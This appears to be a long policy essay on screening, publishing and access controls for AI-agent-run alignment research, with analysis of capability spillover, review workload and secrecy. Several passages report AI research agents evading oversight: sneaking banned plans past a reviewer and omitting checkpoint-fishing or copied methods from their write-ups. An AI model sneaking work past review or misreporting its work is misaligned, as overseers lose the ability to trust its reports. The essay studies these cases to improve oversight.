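A workable screen would let most experiments run, test every result for capability gains, and ask people to review a small share of the methods before anyone builds on them. Research reviews in the life sciences offer some useful parts, such as criteria based on outcomes, a written declaration before the work starts, random audits, and a duty to stop and report surprises. But officials designed those reviews for projects that are slower and more expensive than alignment research by AI agents, and whose dangers are easier to recognise.

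### What doesn't carry over from biology

The 2012 policy on dual-use biology started from a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. A similar list of dangerous alignment methods would be hard to write, because the methods that also advance capabilities are often the most ordinary ones. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation made up 84% of what the AI agents in Anthropic's August study proposed, so a list that included them would cover most of that work.

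The harm is also harder to picture than in virology, where a researcher can ask what would happen if one virus escaped or one person misused a result. A capability spillover makes dangerous AI systems arrive a little sooner for everyone, and few methods matter much on their own. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of a hundred methods that together save developers several months.

Biologists can often change an experiment to remove the danger and keep the knowledge, for example by using a weakened strain. That doesn't work when the useful property and the hazardous one are the same. Weak-to-strong training has this problem because it succeeds only if the strong model becomes more accurate.

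Reviewers' incentives are also worse than they were at NIH. NIH had a conflict of interest because it wanted the research it funded to go ahead. An AI developer that screens its own alignment research can sell any capability gain the screen finds.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) points out that US biology rules also depend on federal grants. The leading AI developers pay for their own research, but a law could cover them directly. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that developers file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government on how far they have automated AI research and how well people oversee it. They would also have to report any material change within four business days. Officials would know about the research as a whole but wouldn't screen individual methods.

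In one respect, AI research is easier to screen than research on viruses. A laboratory has to make a modified virus to find out whether it spreads more easily. A small model that has become slightly better at mathematics endangers nobody, so a developer can run the experiment, measure the gain and then decide who may use the method. The developer can't easily remove an idea from the agents' notes and shared forum, so it has to run the test before an agent posts its result.

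### A screen in five stages

1. Before training anything, the agent writes a declaration. It describes the method, lists the general skills it might improve, and explains whether it would still work if someone replaced the safety data with, say, mathematics problems.
2. A separate model reads the declaration and the code and compares them with written criteria. It clears narrow methods and flags doubtful ones.
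3. An evaluator tests the trained model for capability gains as well as losses.
4. People review everything that either check has flagged.
5. The reviewers let the method proceed, restrict who may see or use it, ask for a redesign, or stop the work.

Anthropic's software already contains much of the first three stages. Chen and colleagues freeze each agent's short paper under a permanent identifier before any result exists, so the agent can't revise it to fit the results. Approval covers only the exact code that the monitor read, so an agent that edits its code has to apply again. The evaluator won't score unapproved methods. The developer would mainly have to add questions about capabilities to the paper and a check for capability gains to the evaluator.

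The agents' own declarations need checking. In eight of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, an agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. One agent wanted to copy the format of a sycophancy test and planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these eight methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

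The people who launch a run should also declare the research question, the models, and the score that the agents will maximise. The choice of score affects every method that follows, since agents told to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) are in effect looking for capability gains.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) made a similar recommendation to governments and foundations that fund alignment research. They suggested that applicants explain in detail why a project reduces risk in particular, and that critics then look for flaws in the explanation. They worried, among other things, that researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities would describe their work as alignment to get funding.

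If a method that passed the screen turns out to improve capabilities in a larger model, the team should stop and report it, as the biology rules require for unexpected results.

### Draft criteria and four examples

The U.S. government's 2026 policy on risky biology combines a list of outcomes with a test of how serious the consequences could be. A version for alignment research might cover any method that experts give at least a one-in-ten chance of:

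1. improving a model at skills the method doesn't target;
2. reducing the computing power, data or human labour needed to reach a given level of performance;
3. providing a training signal for work that developers can't currently grade;
4. making agents better at AI research, or automating a step that still needs a person.

The gain would also have to be material, meaning it is large enough to matter, could plausibly carry over to the most capable models, and isn't something developers already have. The one-in-ten figure is arbitrary, but stating a probability would avoid the confusion that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" caused in biology.

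| Result | Does it meet the criteria? | What the capability test would find | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that stops a model from giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Probably not, because it targets one behaviour | Little or no change | Proceed |
| A new test for deception | No, because it adds no skill and saves no resources | Nothing, because there is no newly trained model | Proceed |
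| A reward model that needs only a tenth of the usual human ratings | Yes, because it makes feedback cheaper for almost any task | Possibly a gain, once someone trains a model with it | Restrict or redesign |
| An interpretability tool that shows how a model retrieves facts from its prompt | Unclear | No change | Proceed, and review again if it suggests a better model design |

The deception test passes the screen even though a developer with better tests may feel able to move faster. Counting this as a spillover would make every good safety tool suspect, and more reliable tools would be more suspect.

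The reward model is the hardest case. Reviewers could ask the team to redesign it so that it recognises only dishonest answers. But if the savings come from the training method, anyone who knows the method could still apply it to general ratings of quality, so deciding who gets to see the method is more important than redesigning the model.

To screen the interpretability tool, reviewers would have to predict what other people might invent. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 project that let models handle longer texts. Its developers wrote that it "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Reviewers would probably have approved the earlier interpretability work, and it's hard to see what evidence could have changed their minds.

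Someone also has to decide how large a gain counts as "material". Suppose that the industry's training methods become three times as efficient every year, and that doubling the training compute adds two points to a benchmark score. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 is then equivalent to about two months of progress on the skill being tested, but it adds only half a point to the score. An evaluator might need nearly 30,000 questions to detect that difference reliably. With 2,000 questions, the smallest detectable gain is about two points, equivalent to more than seven months of progress. A quick test would therefore catch only large gains, and reviewers would have to judge the smaller ones from the declaration and the code.

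### How much work would it create?

The August study produced 1,601 methods. Suppose that 2% of them, or 32, materially improve capabilities, and that the automated stages flag 90% of these (the sensitivity) and clear 95% of the others (the specificity). All three percentages are invented.

real gains flagged = 32 × 0.90 ≈ 29

real gains missed = 32 − 29 = 3

false alarms = 1,569 × 0.05 ≈ 78

total flagged = 29 + 78 = 107

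If each review takes four hours, human review of the 107 methods takes about 430 hours, or nearly 11 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Almost three-quarters of those methods are false alarms. If only 0.2% of all the methods screened carry a gain, reviewers see about 83 methods, of which three carry one. People who find nothing wrong week after week tend to stop looking carefully. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which recommends institutional dual-use review for AI systems that do science, warns that human review can become perfunctory.

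A second automated check on fresh questions would cut the false alarms from 78 to about four, if it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent. It would also cut the number of real gains caught from 29 to 26, so the screen would miss six instead of three. People would then have about 30 methods to review, which would take 120 hours. The second check wouldn't help with gains in skills that neither check covers.

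Agents can also wear a screen down by trying again. If an agent submits five variants of a method with a real gain, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This can happen without the agent intending it, because agents routinely submit many variants of a promising idea. Reviewers would therefore need to treat close variants of a flagged method as flagged too.

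### Two days against ninety

Federal reviewers have 90 days to review a risky biology project. An agent run in the August study takes up to two days and tests about 150 methods, so one team of agents could finish 45 runs and test nearly 7,000 methods during one review. Even the 30-day review for emergencies would allow 15 runs.

Human reviewers would have to work closer to the agents' pace. With the error rates above, each two-day run produces about ten flags, which take 40 hours to review, so each team of five agents would need three or four full-time reviewers. At Anthropic's figure of $4 an hour each, the agents cost about $960 per run, excluding GPUs. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, the reviewers would cost $6,000 per run.

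A developer could do less reviewing by approving a whole run in advance, within limits on the models, the data and the score, and then reviewing only the few methods it wants to use. Most methods will never be used outside the leaderboard, so any capability gains from them would do no harm.

While a flagged method waits, the other agents can't learn from it. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the headroom the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They tried this only once. A screen would probably cause a smaller loss because it would hold back only some of the posts, but the loss could still be significant if the flagged methods were the best ones.

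The developer would also need a rule for methods that nobody reviews in time. If these go ahead automatically, any method can get through when the panel is overloaded. If they have to wait, a burst of false alarms can stop the alignment programme.

The screen's records create a risk, because a two-sided test sorts alignment methods by how much they improve capabilities, and a capabilities team would want that list. If any employee can read it, the company may end up with more spillover than it had without a screen.

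### Can language models do the sorting?

In biology, models can pick out research that looks relevant to dual use, but they are inconsistent about how serious it is. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter over the titles and abstracts of about 52,700 biology preprints on bioRxiv, which left 2,361. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read the 1,000 most recent and scored each three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could change which species a pathogen infects. Of these, 232 papers averaged at least 3 on some criterion.

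Papers picked at random from those the filter had rejected scored close to zero, so the method can separate ordinary biology from work on dangerous subjects. Its finer judgements are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and only eight reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative ones. Agreement was worst on whether a paper described how to make or acquire something dangerous. A second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave the same kind of papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Two screeners with the same instructions could therefore flag very different numbers of papers.

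Human experts didn't check the results on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers were worrying or how many worrying papers the model missed.

Other tests look better but are easier:

- *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses. Its developers used language models to write 1,200 dangerous research goals and about 2,000 safe ones. In a preliminary analysis, the system passed every check. A real researcher with a doubtful project would describe it more carefully than a model told to write a dangerous goal.
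- Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In monthly tests by NIST, the US standards agency, their median sensitivity in July 2026 was about 97% and their median accuracy about 98%. But they can compare each order with known sequences, and there is no such reference for capability gains.
- *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) gives an accidental example. Researchers asked Claude to summarise 49,683 ordinary Japanese research projects, and it declined about 200, or 0.4%, because of concerns about viruses and other possible dual uses. That is a low rate, but Claude had only to summarise work that a public funder had already approved.

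A larger body of evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers sort through thousands of papers to find those relevant to a question. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) collects results from several such tests. This table applies three of them to the 1,601 alignment methods, again supposing that 32 carry a material gain:

| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Methods flagged | Real gains missed | Hours of human review |
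|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 90% | 95% | 107 | 3 | 430 |
| GPT-4 on a review of 1,381 papers | 80.6% | 99.6% | 32 | 6 | 130 |
| GPT-4 on a review of 3,146 papers | 87.5% | 85.5% | 256 | 4 | 1,020 |
| A language model on 22,666 papers | 97.1% | 37.7% | 1,009 | 1 | 4,030 |

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones should do better, but their accuracy may still vary with the kind of research they screen. GPT-4 produced eight times as many flags with one set of papers as with the other, so a developer couldn't assume that a screener tuned on sycophancy methods would work equally well on interpretability research. The developer would have to measure the error rates for each kind of work, using methods whose effect on capabilities it already knew.

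No model in these tests was asked to predict whether an alignment method would improve capabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether an experiment will succeed, and a similar forecaster could help with triage. Capabilities researchers could also use it to choose which experiments to try first, so the forecaster might itself meet the screening criteria.

For now, automated checks seem most useful for clearing routine work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI-generated proposals will increase the load on ethics boards, and suggests automated checks for low-risk studies that follow a template. It cites *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), a pilot that tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could find the aims, design, risks and benefits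 in clinical research documents. Finding a stated risk is easier than noticing one the researcher left out.

### What conference review has changed

The main AI conferences already have a form of ethics review, but it comes late and doesn't check for acceleration. In 2023, reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the largest, flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions for possible ethical problems (NeurIPS, 2023). They could choose from categories such as bias, privacy and legal compliance, but had no category for speeding up dangerous capabilities. The closest category, inappropriate applications and impact, accounted for 76 papers in the main track.

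Volunteers with relevant expertise then review the flagged papers. NeurIPS (2026) asks each volunteer to review up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July. The volunteers advise the programme committee and recommend changes, but only the committee can reject a paper, and it rarely does so on ethical grounds. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) acknowledges that ordinary reviewers miss some papers that need attention, and that people could abuse an extra round of review to delay a paper.

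*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examined whether ethics flags change the research, using submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Of 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, and the researchers found later versions of 446 of those. Of these later versions, 217 had no changes related to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as an added safety evaluation or tighter control of the data.

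Authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the promises after a rejection. The next conference's reviewers usually had no way to know about the earlier flag. The 17% figure may understate the effect, because the study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned after a flag, or overstate it, because some authors would have changed their methods anyway.

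Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing projects before experiments begin and requiring authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Both ideas suit automated research, because the declaration already comes before the experiments, and software can attach a flag to a method and to every later method that reuses its code.

### Review boards for AI research

Stanford University has tried reviewing AI projects before they start. US ethics boards for research on people can't do this, because under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. Stanford therefore created a separate panel with members from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI funding programme don't get the money until they have answered the panel's concerns.

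*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for at least one round of changes or discussion on all of the large grants and 29% of the small ones. Dual use was among the problems it raised most often. In a survey of participants, 58% said the process had influenced their research design, and all were willing to go through it again.

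That is more encouraging than the conference figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Stanford figure comes from what researchers said about themselves, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared the papers. A researcher who has just received a grant also has some reason to describe the process favorably.

Levi explains in Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the system depends on a funder willing to withhold money. An AI company could withhold computing power instead. Agents can't train a model without GPUs, so the company could require a completed declaration before providing them. An internal panel would then have the kind of influence over private research that biology reviewers get from federal grants.

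Some companies already have ethics boards. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* gives the example of DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, while a Microsoft committee only advises the company's leaders. A panel that screened alignment research would need binding powers, because it would often advise giving up something profitable.

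People have also proposed boards specifically for AI research. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, observed that those calling for one hadn't seriously considered how to design it. Several objections apply to any design:

- The board may exist mainly for show. Bernstein and colleagues cite research that companies' compliance departments don't necessarily make them behave more ethically.
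- Members drawn from the field they oversee may not be objective about its risks, a doubt that *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* raises about biology's self-regulating committees.
- Researchers may have no way to appeal. The same paper notes that it is hard to challenge the decisions of many ethics boards.

Outside members would help keep the screen objective, but they would see valuable secrets, so a company would want to choose people it trusted. A reasonable compromise might be a small internal panel that reports to the company's board of directors rather than to its research managers. Outside auditors could recheck a random sample of the panel's decisions. This is easier in AI than in biology because auditors can rerun a capability test on a stored model in minutes or hours.

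### Would it slow safety work more than capabilities work?

A screen on alignment research alone could make people less safe, since capabilities research wouldn't face the same delay. The earlier model of two timelines shows when the screen is worth having. In that model, a spillover of x months leaves alignment x − 6 months late. Suppose the screen delays alignment by d months and prevents r months of the spillover:

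months by which alignment is late = x − 6 + d − r

The screen helps only if the months of acceleration it prevents (r) exceed the months of delay it causes (d). Under the pessimistic estimate based on Anthropic's compute, ordinary spillovers total about 1.4 months. If that is right, even a perfect screen isn't worth a delay of more than about six weeks. A real one would prevent less, because other people may discover whatever the company holds back. Guest and colleagues, like Carlsmith, suspect that incidental gains from alignment research are small.

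This is a strong argument against reviewing everything thoroughly, but it doesn't rule out a fast screen for rare, large gains like the one critics attribute to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the example with 1,601 methods, 93% pass without human review. If the automated checks take minutes and reviewers see only the largest apparent gains, the delay could be a few days.

Another weakness of screening only alignment research is that a team can avoid the screen by calling its project capabilities research. A company could prevent this by requiring a declaration for all automated research. Most capabilities projects would then meet the criteria, since improving capabilities is their aim. Reviewing them one at a time would achieve little, so the company would have to decide how much acceleration to allow overall.

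*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an arrangement of this kind for a single, centralised project to build very capable AI. Its board would set firm limits on what automated research systems may do on their own, and oversight would increase as those systems sped up the work. Competing companies have less reason to accept such limits, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

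An international agreement could apply the limits to everyone. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and restrict research. He acknowledges that its inspectors would find it hard to tell benign from dangerous research. They would also be judging the work of companies and governments that have a reason to mislead them.

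## Would restricting publication help?

Restricting publication can delay the spread of a capability gain from one developer to others, often by only a few months. It can't stop the developer that made the discovery from using it, and it makes alignment research harder to check. So the best case is for holding back only a few methods for a limited time, especially when the people who found them don't work for a leading developer.

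### From full release to secrecy

Anthropic published the code and data as well as the results from both of its 2026 studies of automated alignment research (Wen et al. and Chen et al.). But in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. OpenAI similarly predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, while making it more important to share safety research.

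Both policies sort research by topic, so they help little with work that advances both safety and capabilities. Anthropic treated weak-to-strong training as safety research, although success at it also improves capabilities, and released everything another team would need to continue the search.

Another option is to publish later. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer-science graduates had built and released their own copy. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe discuss the case in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). A training method is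 harder to release in stages than a model that comes in several sizes, because a short description may be enough for a competent team to reproduce the method.

Google DeepMind has delayed papers for a different reason. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff said the company had become reluctant to release results that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

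A developer can also publish a finding but withhold the details. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning had taught its o1 models to reason at length, and that this made them much better at mathematics and coding. It said little about how the training worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and published its training method. OpenAI's announcement may itself have helped competitors by showing that the approach worked.

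In 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested sharing some dual-use alignment findings only with people who work on safeguards for powerful AI. They named Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as organisations that might pass such findings on. They didn't recommend restricting sharing as a general practice, because it would make findings harder to scrutinise and build on. Conjecture, a London AI company, adopted an internal version of restricted sharing in 2022, with separate rules for secret, private and public projects.

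The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went furthest in restricting publication. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would keep results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI worried about speeding up capabilities, and it also wanted to let its researchers think without weighing the danger of each idea. Two years later it said the research had largely failed. Outsiders never saw most of the work, so they can't tell whether the ideas were bad or whether someone else could have made them work.

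### Who gains most from a published result

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume publishing their work helps defenders more than it helps people who would misuse it. Many researchers had borrowed that assumption from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the developer can write a fix and send it to every user. But if an AI model writes convincing propaganda, for example, nobody can send the public an update that makes them immune to it.

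Their framework has five factors. The first two determine how much publication helps attackers, and the other three how much it helps defenders. The last column adapts the factors to acceleration, with capabilities teams in place of attackers and alignment researchers in place of defenders.

| Factor | Question about misuse | Question about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Access without publication | Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Would capabilities teams soon find the method themselves? |
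| Ability to use it | Do attackers have the skills and equipment? | Do other developers have the staff, agents and computing power? |
| Effort on solutions | Would publication bring in more defenders? | Would more alignment researchers build on the method? |
| Existence of a solution | Can anyone fix the weakness? | Would the method help to align much more capable systems? |
| Ease of spreading it | Can everyone at risk get the fix? | Would developers adopt the method, including careless ones? |

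The first two factors together imply that publication makes the most difference to groups that could use a finding but wouldn't have made it themselves. A leading developer may be about to discover the method anyway, and a hobbyist may not have the chips to exploit it. A well-funded company slightly behind the leaders benefits more than either. Capable research agents increase the number of companies in this position, because a company without expert staff can ask agents to implement the paper.

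The first factor can favour publication. Suppose a method makes research 5% faster for anyone who uses it. Without a paper, rival capabilities teams would find it in 6 months and keep it to themselves, so alignment researchers elsewhere would need 18 months to find it.

progress gained from publishing = speed-up × months until the group would have found the method

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, publishing brings the rivals' work forward by about 9 days and the alignment researchers' work by about 27, so alignment gains more. But if the method makes capabilities research 20% faster and alignment research only 5% faster, the rivals gain 36 days, and publishing does more harm than good. Deciding whether to publish a method therefore requires knowing how soon each group would find it without publication, as well as how much it speeds up capabilities research.

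The adaptation fits badly in one respect, because a defence can sometimes make a published misuse danger harmless but can't undo acceleration. In 2019, for example, researchers in Seattle built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that it was also the best available detector of its own articles. They used this result to argue for releasing such models. But once other developers have used a method to train better models, no later discovery can restore the months of preparation that people lost.

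### The debate over interpretability

Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) is a language-model design that grew out of Anthropic's research on how Transformers learn from their prompts. Some people concerned about AI safety saw it as a warning that interpretability could advance capabilities, and in 2023 interpretability researchers argued about whether to publish their work. The argument prompted Hobbhahn and Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the step-by-step processes inside a model.

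Hobbhahn and Chan think the value of restricting publication depends on how easily a result helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities. They propose showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

One commenter wanted more restraint in publishing, because improving a model seems easier than understanding it and far more people have an incentive to improve models. Even a finding that helps capabilities and safety research equally might therefore produce more capability than safety. The commenter also doubted that researchers need public papers to recruit colleagues, and suggested invitation-only workshops.

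Another commenter on the same essay saw no reason to treat interpretability as a special danger, arguing that researchers of any kind should hold back a result if they strongly suspect it would advance capabilities. The commenter contrasted this with nuclear physics, where scientists had a specific reason to fear a bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Interpretability researchers rarely know, as Szilard and Fermi did, which result is dangerous and who might use it.

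People also disagree about whether more understandable models would be safer. Supporters of publishing hope that developers will adopt designs that people can understand, which would help alignment even if the designs also performed better. Critics reply that someone could build a powerful system from well-understood parts and still not understand the system as a whole.

The historical evidence is mixed. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an essay about H3, Chan wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that to his knowledge none had contributed to the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. He didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything. If few advances last, past cases are little help in judging the risk, and a single lasting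 advance could have a very large effect.

H3 may have had more influence than Chan expected. Its ideas went into Mamba, a state space model from late 2023, and companies including Nvidia and AI21 Labs have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to this, because H3's designers also drew on years of other work on state space models.

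A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a broader view of what counts and credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. This includes the study of odd patterns in which a model attends heavily to unimportant words. Much of the work was informal analysis by people trying to fix a problem. The essay welcomes these improvements and urges researchers to look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". That path is a reason for caution for anyone worried about accelerating capabilities.

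On this evidence, Hobbhahn and Chan's case-by-case approach seems better than a general rule against publishing interpretability research. But it depends on researchers recognising when a result is dangerous, and Anthropic's researchers could hardly have foreseen H3.

### When AI agents read the papers

Publication used to inform mainly human researchers. Now an AI agent can read a paper during a project, or a developer can train its next model on the paper so that the model can use its method without looking it up. This helps agents working on capabilities as well as those working on alignment.

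In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of how well agents do without the relevant paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique published in January in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

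GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to.

Two newer models did better, though neither matched the original paper's results. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of remembering its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but switched to another method after several failed experiments.

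The newer models may be better researchers than the older ones, so the difference in their scores may not all come from having read the paper. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ExploitGym doesn't test AI research, but the result suggests that Astra could have beaten Sol without knowing about SDPO. The two Claude models are a closer match, since *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* finds mostly modest improvements from one to the other. But Fable 5.1 is the model that abandoned SDPO, so its higher score is little evidence of the paper's value.

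A cleaner test would give the same model the task with and without the paper. Owen and Bye tried this by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still didn't match the original result. They conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

Another 2026 study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points more towards ideas and judgement as what agents lack. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A paper published without code helps agents more if they lack good ideas than if they lack skill in execution, because its methods supply some of the missing ideas.

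Agents in the August alignment study had plenty of published ideas to draw on. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review that normally comes first, the share of the sycophancy headroom that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They detected no difference when they removed internet access.

They ran each version only once. The full system closed 29.4% of the headroom in this comparison and 23.3% in the one that tested the shared forum, so much of the nine-point gap could be luck. The experiment also didn't test what would happen if the papers had never existed, because Claude Opus 4.8 had probably learned about many of them in training and agents without the survey could still search the web. The gap is a rough estimate of how much organising published knowledge helps, which could be less or more than the knowledge itself helps.

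Other results from the study show more directly how much alignment agents rely on publications. Nearly all of the sycophancy proposals built on one 2023 paper, and the jailbreak methods built on a 2024 interpretability paper. If those researchers had kept their results private, Anthropic's agents would have had less research to build on.

Agents can sometimes do well while imitating published work less. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the agents did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the separate Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These agents had still read the literature, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without it.

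The SDPO test also suggests how quickly a paper can reach new models. The paper came out in January, and by October at least two new models appeared to know the method. A six-month embargo might therefore keep a method out of one generation of models. But agents inside the company that discovered the method could still read internal reports about it the day they were written.

### What secrecy costs

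Secrecy makes errors in alignment research harder to catch. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. If either team had kept its work private, the other's conclusion might have gone unchallenged.

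Checking matters even more when agents write the papers. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye found the problem by reading the agents' working records. An outside reader with only the finished paper would probably have missed it, so useful checking may require access to more than the published paper.

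A small trusted group can do some of this work, but it would have fewer people to spot errors, and they might share the authors' assumptions. A company that picks its own reviewers can also avoid difficult ones.

Secrecy also makes people repeat work. Restricting publication is meant to delay capabilities teams by making them rediscover methods, but it also delays alignment research, which has far fewer researchers and much less computing power. If a company spends a month on an alignment method that doesn't work and tells nobody, another company may spend a month on it too.

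The most serious harm from restricting publication may be that rivals never adopt a safety method, since one of them may be the company that builds a dangerous system. Suppose a careful company finds a way to make agents honest but keeps it secret because it also makes them 3% better at research. Competitors would then build agents that are almost as capable but less honest. Secrecy does more harm than good when a method has a large safety benefit and a small capability gain.

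Restrictions can also hide embarrassing results. When OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's design and training in 2023, it cited both competition and safety, and readers couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. A rule that lets a company withhold papers "for safety" would be easy to abuse, particularly when the papers show that its own models are unsafe. To reduce this risk, the company could tell an outside body what it withheld and why, and publish the safety findings even when it withholds the training method.

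These drawbacks are a reason to keep restrictions few and short. A company could publish most alignment work in full, but withhold for perhaps six months the code and key details of any method that produces a large, general capability gain. During that time, safety teams elsewhere could test the method under a confidentiality agreement. Some of these teams work for rival developers, so the agreement would have to forbid them from passing the method to their capabilities colleagues, and a breach would be hard to prove. Journals and conferences couldn't enforce such a policy by themselves because authors can publish elsewhere, which is also why biology journals rarely stop a paper.

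### The company that made the discovery

Withholding a paper does not stop the company that produced it from using the result. If Anthropic had kept its weak-to-strong methods secret, its capabilities teams could still have tried them on the next Claude model. The companies with the most computing power for automated alignment research are also trying to build the most capable systems, so this limit applies to much of the important research.

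Whether keeping a new method secret delays the first dangerous system depends on who discovers the method. Suppose the leading developer would build such a system in month 24 and its nearest rival in month 27, and the method would save either of them two months.

| Who finds the method | If they publish it | If they keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Leader in month 22, rival in month 25 | Leader in month 22, rival in month 27 |
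| The rival | Leader in month 22, rival in month 25 | Leader in month 24, rival in month 25 |
| A university or nonprofit | Leader in month 22, rival in month 25 | Leader in month 24, rival in month 27 |

If the leader finds the method, the system arrives in month 22 whether or not the leader publishes. If anyone else finds it, secrecy delays the system by two months, assuming the leader doesn't discover the method independently. MIRI's policy made sense in this respect because MIRI had no product team that could use its results. But a university or nonprofit also depends more on publication, since it has no model of its own to apply a safety method to.

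In this example, secrecy extends the leader's lead from three months to five. A cautious leader could use the extra two months to test its system without being overtaken, while a less cautious one could use them to gain customers and get further ahead. The leader could promise to spend the time on safety, but outsiders would struggle to check that without knowing what the company had discovered and which of its teams were using it.

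## Would restricting access help?

Restricting access can keep a developer's research agents away from most outsiders until someone else offers similar ones, and it can give safety researchers better tools than they would otherwise have. It does little about spillovers into capabilities work inside the developer, unless the developer also restricts its own capabilities teams. The developer can limit who uses the agents, how much computing power they get and for what, and which employees see the results.

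### Who may use the AI researcher

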